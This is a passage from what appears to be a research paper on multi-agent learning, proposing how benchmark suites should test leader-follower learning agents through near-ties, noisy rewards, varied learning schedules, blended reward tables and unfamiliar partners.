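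By contrast, L* is 100 in Yu and Chen's game and 800 in Games 1 and 2 when those are built for a million rounds. So algorithms could do well in all the standard games here and still fail in the cases that make the theory difficult. A suite could include Games 1 and 2 with the near-tie set to suit the length of the test. For 1,000 rounds, the length of one run in Lee and colleagues' tournament, δ would be about 0.016. The suite would need both games because always playing (a₁, b₁) meets both equilibrium targets in Game 1 but not in Game 2.

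The agents would also have to learn their own rewards from noisy observations. Neither tournament of learning agents requires this, since Powers and Shoham's agents know the payoffs and DUOS receives its own payoff table.

A suite should also vary how fast each agent learns and when it starts learning. The game in which two ExploreThenCommit learners fail suits this test because both agents rank its outcomes identically. If changing the follower's exploration period from 100 rounds to 10,000 lowers both payoffs, conflicting goals can't be the cause. Lee and colleagues partly cover learning speed by including an independent learner that learns faster than any used in DUOS's training. None of the suites in the comparison table systematically varies when each agent starts to learn. Such a test should report payoffs over the whole run as well as at the end, since a pair may reach a good outcome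 only after a delay that lowers their total payoffs.

The existing suites GAMUT and Melting Pot include games that range from direct conflict to shared interests. But the games also differ in rules and size, so it is hard to tell how much of a change in performance comes from the agents' goals. A more controlled test would keep the leader's rewards fixed and change the follower's in steps, for example by blending the leader's rewards with an unrelated reward table in different proportions. Blending can also create or remove near-ties, so the test would need to report L* at each step.

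Finally, agents should be tested with partners whose algorithms they don't know. Melting Pot and the Concordia contest keep their test partners hidden, but those partners don't update their policies during the test. Lee and colleagues pair DUOS with several learning algorithms it wasn't trained with, but some of its rivals can read their opponents' policies, and DUOS sees its partner's actions. None of these suites tests the strongly decentralised case, in which a leader sees only its own noisy rewards while an unfamiliar follower is still learning.
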